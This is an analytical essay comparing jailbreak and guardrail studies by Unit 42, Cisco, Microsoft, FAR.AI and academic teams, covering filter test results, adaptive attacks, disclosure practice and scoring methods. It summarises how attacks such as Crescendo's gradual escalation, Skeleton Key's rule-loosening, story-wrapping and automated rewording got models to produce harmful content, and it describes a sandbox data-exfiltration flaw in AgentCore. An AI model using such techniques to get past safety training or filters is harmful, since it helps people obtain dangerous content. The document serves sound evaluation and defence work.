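A commercial motive is a reason to check the numbers, but it doesn't make a result false, and Unit 42 has often published enough detail for readers to do the checking. But readers can't tell from these checks which studies a company chose not to run or publish. Unit 42 has published tests of filters from cloud platforms and an open-source project, and these posts contain no comparable test of Prisma AIRS.

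### Whether filters work

Tests with fixed prompts favour filters. In the Bad Likert Judge study, the strongest filters seem to have removed about nine tenths of the successful attacks, although Unit 42 misreported the figure. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, published in June 2025, reported a fuller test. It compared the filters of three unnamed cloud platforms, with the same model behind each and the filters at their strictest settings. The test used 1,000 innocent requests and 123 jailbreak prompts. The jailbreaks came from a public collection, JailbreakBench, and human reviewers had confirmed that each had worked before.

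| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks the input filter blocked, of 123 | 65 (53%) | 112 (91%) | 114 (92%) |
| Innocent requests the input filter blocked, of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Jailbreaks the model's training stopped, of 123 | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Further jailbreaks the output filter stopped | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Harmful answers left with training and output filter | 5 | 1 | 6 |
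| Harmful answers left with training and input filter | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The model's own training stopped 109 of the 123 jailbreaks without any filter, which weakens the case for the filters that Palo Alto Networks sells. But filters helped with the other 14. Adding only an output filter left between one and six harmful answers, and adding only an input filter left five on Platform 1 and none on the other platforms.

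Platform 3's strict filtering blocked 131 innocent requests, 95 of which were maths questions. At these rates, if one request in 1,000 were an attack, Platform 3 would block about 140 innocent requests for each attack it caught, and Platform 2 would block about 7. The extra strictness achieved very little, because Platform 2 caught almost as many attacks.

Some of the post's figures are inconsistent. The summary table lists 58 jailbreaks that Platform 1's input filter missed, but a later breakdown lists 51. One table lists at most two catches by the output filters on any platform, while another lists 8 to 13, perhaps because the researchers had the input filters on for one count and off for the other. Platform 1's input filter was by far the weakest on either count of misses.

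The more important limitation, which Schulhoff complains about, is that these jailbreaks were already known. People had written them to attack other models, and the makers of the filters could have seen them in advance.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the kind of test he wants. Schulhoff co-wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it is on the 2026 programme of USENIX Security, a leading academic conference. The team attacked 12 published defences, adapting the attack to each one, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original evaluations of most of the defences had found attack success rates near zero.

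Four of the 12 defences were filters. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The test conditions favoured the attackers, who could see each filter's confidence score and had a large computing budget. The tests also concerned prompt injection, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. *STACK*, a study by FAR.AI, provides more direct evidence. Added filters cut the attack success rate to 0% on a set of catastrophic requests, but an attack the researchers then designed for those filters succeeded 71% of the time.

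Newer systems may hold up better, as FAR.AI's July 2026 test suggests, though it isn't clear how much of the credit belongs to filters.

Schulhoff's claim that filters don't work goes further than the paper he helped write. Nasr and colleagues call filters "useful—but limited", since they are fairly easy to add and they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Unit 42's results fit that view. A filter is worth having against people who copy known jailbreaks, but a company that expects a determined attacker shouldn't rely on it.

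One of the bypassed filters came from Protect AI, which Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, had finished buying three months before the paper appeared. The filter dates from 2024 and is not Prisma AIRS, so customers can't infer from its failure how Prisma AIRS would perform. Still, the company had called Protect AI's technology a cornerstone of that platform, so customers could reasonably ask for the same test on the current product.

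In March 2026, Unit 42 published its own evidence against filters. For the prompt-fuzzing study, it automatically reworded each of four questions about building weapons 100 times and gave the rewordings to three chat models and one open-source filter. The filter passed 97 to 99 of every 100 as harmless. The chat models did better, though their results varied widely. The most resistant model gave harmful answers to 1 to 4 of every 100, while the worst single result was 90 of every 100, from the closed-source model on one question.

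The comparison is unfair to the filter. Unit 42 counted a model as beaten only if its answer contained information about a weapon's ingredients, but it counted the filter as beaten whenever a prompt got through, even if the rewording had garbled the request. Together, the filter and the most resistant model would have produced at most four harmful answers per 100 attempts. Unit 42 also doesn't report whether the filter caught the four original questions. If it missed them too, the rewording made no difference, and the filter may not have covered weapons.

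In its study of LLM judges, Unit 42 says that retraining a judge on the inputs that fooled it can cut the attack success rate from about 99% to near zero. Nasr and colleagues give good reason to be cautious about such claims. They tested MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains a model to resist known attacks. Its developers reported that only 2% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded, but 96% of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks did. Unit 42 doesn't say whether it tried new attacks on the retrained judges.

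Both 2026 studies are hard to reconcile with Schulhoff's simple sales explanation, because a company that only wanted to sell filters would have little reason to publicise how badly a filter can fail. They are consistent with a narrower sales argument, that free or built-in filters are inadequate and customers need a better one. In the prompt-fuzzing post, the open-source filter caught between one and three of every 100 reworded prompts. The post ends by recommending Prisma AIRS for blocking unsafe prompts and answers, but gives no figure for how many of the same rewordings it would catch.

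## Disclosure and test design compared with Cisco, Microsoft and academic teams

The developers of a jailbroken model are best placed to act on the result because they can change its training. Security researchers normally follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the product's maker and allow time for a fix before publishing. Unit 42 did this for flaws it found in an Amazon product. In its early jailbreak posts, it didn't say whether it did the same for the developers of the chatbots it tested.

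### What Unit 42 says about disclosure

Both 2024 posts end with a notice that Palo Alto Networks shared the findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies. Unit 42 says members use such findings to protect their customers and disrupt attackers. Members could update their filters, for instance, but they couldn't retrain another company's model. Unit 42 doesn't say in either post that it told the models' developers, and it doesn't quote a reply from any of them.

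The two posts from early 2025 carry the same notice and also don't mention any contact with developers. For *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, researchers attacked 17 unnamed products and jailbroke every one to some extent. One of them, App14, also leaked text from its training data through a trick that had been described publicly in March 2024 and no longer worked on most of the others. This is a specific fault in one product that its maker could probably fix, but the post doesn't say whether Unit 42 reported it. The DeepSeek post doesn't say whether DeepSeek was told of the results before publication.

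Silence doesn't prove that Unit 42 told nobody. But Unit 42 can be very open about disclosure, as Hadad (2026), in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, showed with a report on Amazon's AgentCore, a service for building and running AI agents. Hadad found that code in a supposedly sealed part of AgentCore could exchange data with outside servers. The report names the product and gives the dates of Unit 42's contact with Amazon:

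- 17 November 2025: Unit 42 reported its findings.
- 18 November: Amazon replied that it was investigating.
- 14 December: Amazon asked for more details.
- 28 January 2026: Amazon clarified the findings and promised internal fixes.
- 14 February: Amazon made a safer way of handling credentials the default for new agents.

Unit 42 published on 7 April, 141 days after its first message. By then Amazon had also corrected its documentation, which had promised "complete isolation with no external access". Amazon didn't accept all of the findings, and told Unit 42 that code in the sandbox was meant to be able to reach an internal logging address. In a second article, about default permissions that let one hijacked agent take over others, Unit 42 quoted Amazon's security team as saying that nobody should use those defaults in production. Unit 42 may not have been the first to report the sandbox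 problem. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that the security company BeyondTrust disclosed it to Amazon on 1 September 2025.

The AgentCore articles also end with the Cyber Threat Alliance notice, worded exactly as in the jailbreak posts. The notice is evidently standard text, so readers can't infer from it whether a developer knew of the findings.

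There are some good reasons to treat jailbreaks differently from flaws like these. A jailbreak technique usually works on many companies' models, so there is no single developer to warn. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files, the developer also can't patch the copies people already have. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's policy of telling developers about weaknesses they can patch and sharing unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. Under that policy, Unit 42's silence about DeepSeek's downloadable model is easier to defend than its silence about the closed models in the Deceptive Delight study.

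### The case for and against hiding the names

Unit 42 says in all three of its anonymised early posts that it withheld names because it couldn't test every model or product and didn't want to create a false impression of any provider. Later work from Cisco supports that caution. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) found that closed models ranked in a different order under single-message attacks than under multi-turn attacks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), success rates across the 15 models ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single-message attacks and from 7.9% to 88.3% for multi-turn attacks. A ranking based on Deceptive Delight alone could therefore have been unfair to a model that resisted most other attacks. Conley and Chang dealt with this problem by running both kinds of test.

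Because Unit 42 didn't name the models, nobody outside it can repeat the test on the same ones. Customers can't tell whether they use one of the weak models, and nobody can check later whether its developer improved it. Developers also can't dispute a result for "Model 6", so Unit 42 is less likely to be corrected if it made a mistake.

In May 2026, Struppek and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak that somebody had shared on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The jailbreak worked unchanged on every request, although the new model refused all the same kinds of request when the researchers made them directly. Because they knew which model the jailbreak came from, they could tell that DeepSeek had left a publicly known weakness open. Nobody could check this with Unit 42's 2024 results, because Unit 42 did not name the models it tested.

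### Three tests of DeepSeek

In January 2025, a few weeks after Bad Likert Judge, Unit 42 made an exception and named DeepSeek. It tested no other developer's model for comparison, so a reader could easily conclude that DeepSeek was unusually vulnerable, although Deceptive Delight had worked on eight unnamed models about 65% of the time. Unit 42 had said it wanted to avoid this sort of false impression. The DeepSeek post also lacks the caveat about responsible use that appears in all three anonymised posts.

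Even here, Unit 42 identified the model only as one of the largest and most popular distilled versions, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's answers. It said it had "no reason to believe" that DeepSeek's web service would respond differently, but it didn't report testing the service, which could have had filters that the downloaded model lacked.

Cisco and FAR.AI published their own tests of DeepSeek within days.

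| | Unit 42 | Cisco | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model | A distilled version, not identified | R1 | R1 and R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
| Prompts | Its own, in seven listed scenarios | 50 drawn at random from HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
| Number of cases | Not given | 50 requests | Not given |
| Comparison models | None | Several, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
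| Result | "High" bypass rates, without figures | 100% for R1, 26–96% for the others | Almost no harmful answers without an attack; harmfulness scores above 80% after retraining |

Unit 42's post is a set of demonstrations, which show, for instance, that DeepSeek's first answers were often vague and that follow-up questions drew out more detail. Unit 42 claims high bypass rates, but the post doesn't give the number of attempts or failures, so readers can't check the claim.

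Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania, did provide numbers. It reported in its own post that it used 50 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400, and got an affirmative answer from DeepSeek R1 to every one. The press took the attack success rates for other models from Cisco's chart. SecurityWeek reported 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% to 96% for the rest. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gave 96% for Llama 3.1 405B.

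Fortune (2025) repeated Cisco's statement that the DeepSeek result "contrasts starkly with other leading models". It does contrast with o1's, but the difference between 100% and 96% is only two of 50 requests, which could easily be chance. Even 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of about 93%. Several commenters on Cisco's post noticed this, and one wrote that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better".

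Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including the training that teaches a model to reason step by step, may have made the model less safe. The other models' results don't support this very well. Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1, while o1-preview, the only other reasoning model tested, did best.

Readers can't compare Cisco's 100% success rate with Unit 42's 65%, which is the share of attempts that succeeded. Cisco ran an automated attack and counted the share of requests for which it found a jailbreak, however many tries that took. If each attempt had an independent 65% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 96% of the time (1 − 0.35³).

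FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso et al., 2025) mostly addressed a different question, namely how well a model's refusals survive retraining on harmful examples. Before retraining, the four models tested refused almost everything, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%, so DeepSeek's model was not unusual. In a separate test of about a dozen jailbreak prompts, R1 seemed somewhat less resistant than the others, but the differences depended heavily on the prompt.

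Murphy and colleagues also describe two ways a score can be misleading. One retrained model scored over 93% for harmfulness, but when they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse. And when a model automatically rewrites a harmful request to get it accepted, it sometimes produces a harmless one, which the LLM judge may still count as a success. Cisco's attack was also automated, so its result depends on how strictly its staff checked the answers. Cisco's post mentions that people helped verify the jailbreaks, but doesn't give their criteria for a successful one.

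### Cisco's study of open-weight models

Later in 2025, Cisco ran a much larger test, reported in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers sent 1,024 single-message attacks to each of eight named open-weight models and also attacked them over several messages. The average success rate was 13.1% for single messages and 64.2% for conversations. The second figure is very close to Unit 42's 64.6% for Deceptive Delight, but the models, requests and judges were different, so neither result confirms the other.

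Cisco's headline claim was that multi-turn attacks were 2 to 10 times as successful as single-turn attacks, but the ratios in its own table range from 1.7, for Google's Gemma 3-1B (25.86% against 15.33%), to 8.5, for Microsoft's Phi-4 (54.20% against 6.35%). SiliconANGLE repeated Cisco's claim six months later. Unit 42 made the same kind of mistake, but a larger one, with Bad Likert Judge.

The size of the gap also depends on which single-message attacks a team chooses. In its web-products study, Unit 42 found that multi-turn attacks succeeded in 39.5% to 54.6% of attempts to get harmful content, compared with 20.7% to 28.3% for single-message attacks. But the single-message figures averaged six techniques, some of them old and weak, while Unit 42 had picked the two multi-turn techniques it considered most effective. The best single-message technique, which wraps the request in a story, succeeded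 in 52.1% to 73.9% of attempts, a higher rate than either multi-turn technique. Unit 42 warned that its selection might bias the comparison.

Because Cisco named the models, it could discuss why some did better, although its explanations are speculative. Chang and colleagues suggest that Gemma's low attack success rate in multi-turn tests reflects Google's attention to safety, but its single-message rate was above average, which doesn't fit that explanation very well. Gemma is also very small, with about a billion parameters, and may simply have been worse at producing the detailed answers that count as successes. Unit 42 avoids such doubtful judgements about providers by withholding names, but readers can question Cisco's explanation only because they know which model it concerns.

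Cisco used its own commercial product, AI Validation, to run the tests, and says the findings are meant to show the value of professional AI security products. It also warns that its LLM judge produces both false positives and false negatives, and that the results may be hard to reproduce.

### Microsoft's disclosures

Microsoft had already warned several developers about a jailbreak in 2024. The attack, called Crescendo, starts with innocent questions and escalates gradually. Microsoft says it quickly shared the technical details with other AI vendors after discovering the attack, and they then worked on protecting their own systems. It also changed the software behind its Copilot assistants, and found that existing filters worked much better against Crescendo if they checked the whole conversation instead of only the latest message.

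Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes a second technique, which gets a model to loosen its own rules, and states that the affected vendors were told about it before publication. The post lists seven models on which the attack worked, from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere. Microsoft doesn't quote any vendor's reply or give a timeline in either post, so readers have less to check than in Unit 42's AgentCore report. Both posts came out before Deceptive Delight, and Unit 42 cited Crescendo as related work.

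Microsoft was also more open about how it tested Crescendo. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) lists 15 tasks and reports manual tests of 10 of them on seven named systems, with up to four attempts at each. The attack succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of these, both on Google's Gemini, a filter was triggered after the model had complied, and the paper marks them separately so that readers can tell which safeguard failed.

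Russinovich and colleagues also released a program that runs the attack automatically, which helped other researchers test a new defence and find a weakness in the scoring. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), a team used it to run Crescendo against a model with a defence called circuit breakers. Earlier work had found that the defence cut the success rate of single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%, but the automated scorer counted 54.2% of the Crescendo attacks as successes. The team also found that LLM scorers' verdicts didn't always match its definition of a jailbreak, so it redid five attacks by hand.

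Microsoft's post on Skeleton Key provides much weaker evidence. Microsoft reports that the affected models complied fully in every risk category it tried, but doesn't give the number of attempts, the success rate or the scoring method. In that respect, the post is no better than Unit 42's on DeepSeek.

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team drew eight lessons from attacking the company's own products and argued for testing whole systems as well as models. Unit 42 came closest to this in its web-products study, where it attacked products as the public used them, including any filters their makers had added. Bad Likert Judge succeeded in 45.9% of attempts to get harmful content from these products, well below the roughly 75% it achieved on models without filters. The models and requests also differed, so filters may not explain the whole difference,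 but the lower figure better indicates what a user of those products could have done in late 2024.

### The teams side by side

"Unknown" in the table means that the source doesn't say.

| Study | Models named | Public prompt set | Filters | Judge checked against people | Code released | Developers told | Company sells related product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, Deceptive Delight | No | No | Off | No, relied on others' tests | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
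| Unit 42, Bad Likert Judge | No | No | Off, then on | Yes, 85% accuracy | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Unit 42, web products | No | Partly, from published research | As shipped | People judged every answer | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Unit 42, DeepSeek | Developer only | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Cisco, DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | Unknown | People helped verify jailbreaks | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
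| Chang and colleagues (Cisco), open-weight models | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Russinovich and colleagues (Microsoft), Crescendo | Yes | Yes | On in some chat services | People read the top-scoring answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, Skeleton Key | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Murphy and colleagues (FAR.AI), DeepSeek | Yes | Yes | As supplied by developers | People read some answers | Unknown | Unknown | None mentioned |

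Of the teams compared here, only Unit 42 withheld the names of the models it tested. It did so again in its 2025 comparison of filters and its 2026 study of automated rephrasing. Li and Liu, also researchers at the company, followed the usual academic standard and named the models in their logit-gap paper, which they wrote for a conference.

Unit 42's scoring is better than its reputation as a vendor might suggest. Bad Likert Judge is the only study in the table that gives a figure for how often the LLM judge agreed with people, and the web-products researchers judged every answer themselves. By the post's totals, that meant 3,400 attempts for each of eight goals, or 27,200 altogether. Cisco's much larger study of open-weight models includes only a general warning about the judge's errors.

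Only Microsoft reports having told developers about its findings. Unit 42 and Cisco don't mention doing so, and neither does FAR.AI in its 2025 post. Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Microsoft all sell products related to their findings, so commercial interest is no reason to trust Cisco's or Microsoft's numbers more than Unit 42's. Even when a report names the models it tested, others may not be able to repeat the test. One reader of Cisco's DeepSeek post asked for detailed procedures to reproduce the results, and the comments show no reply.
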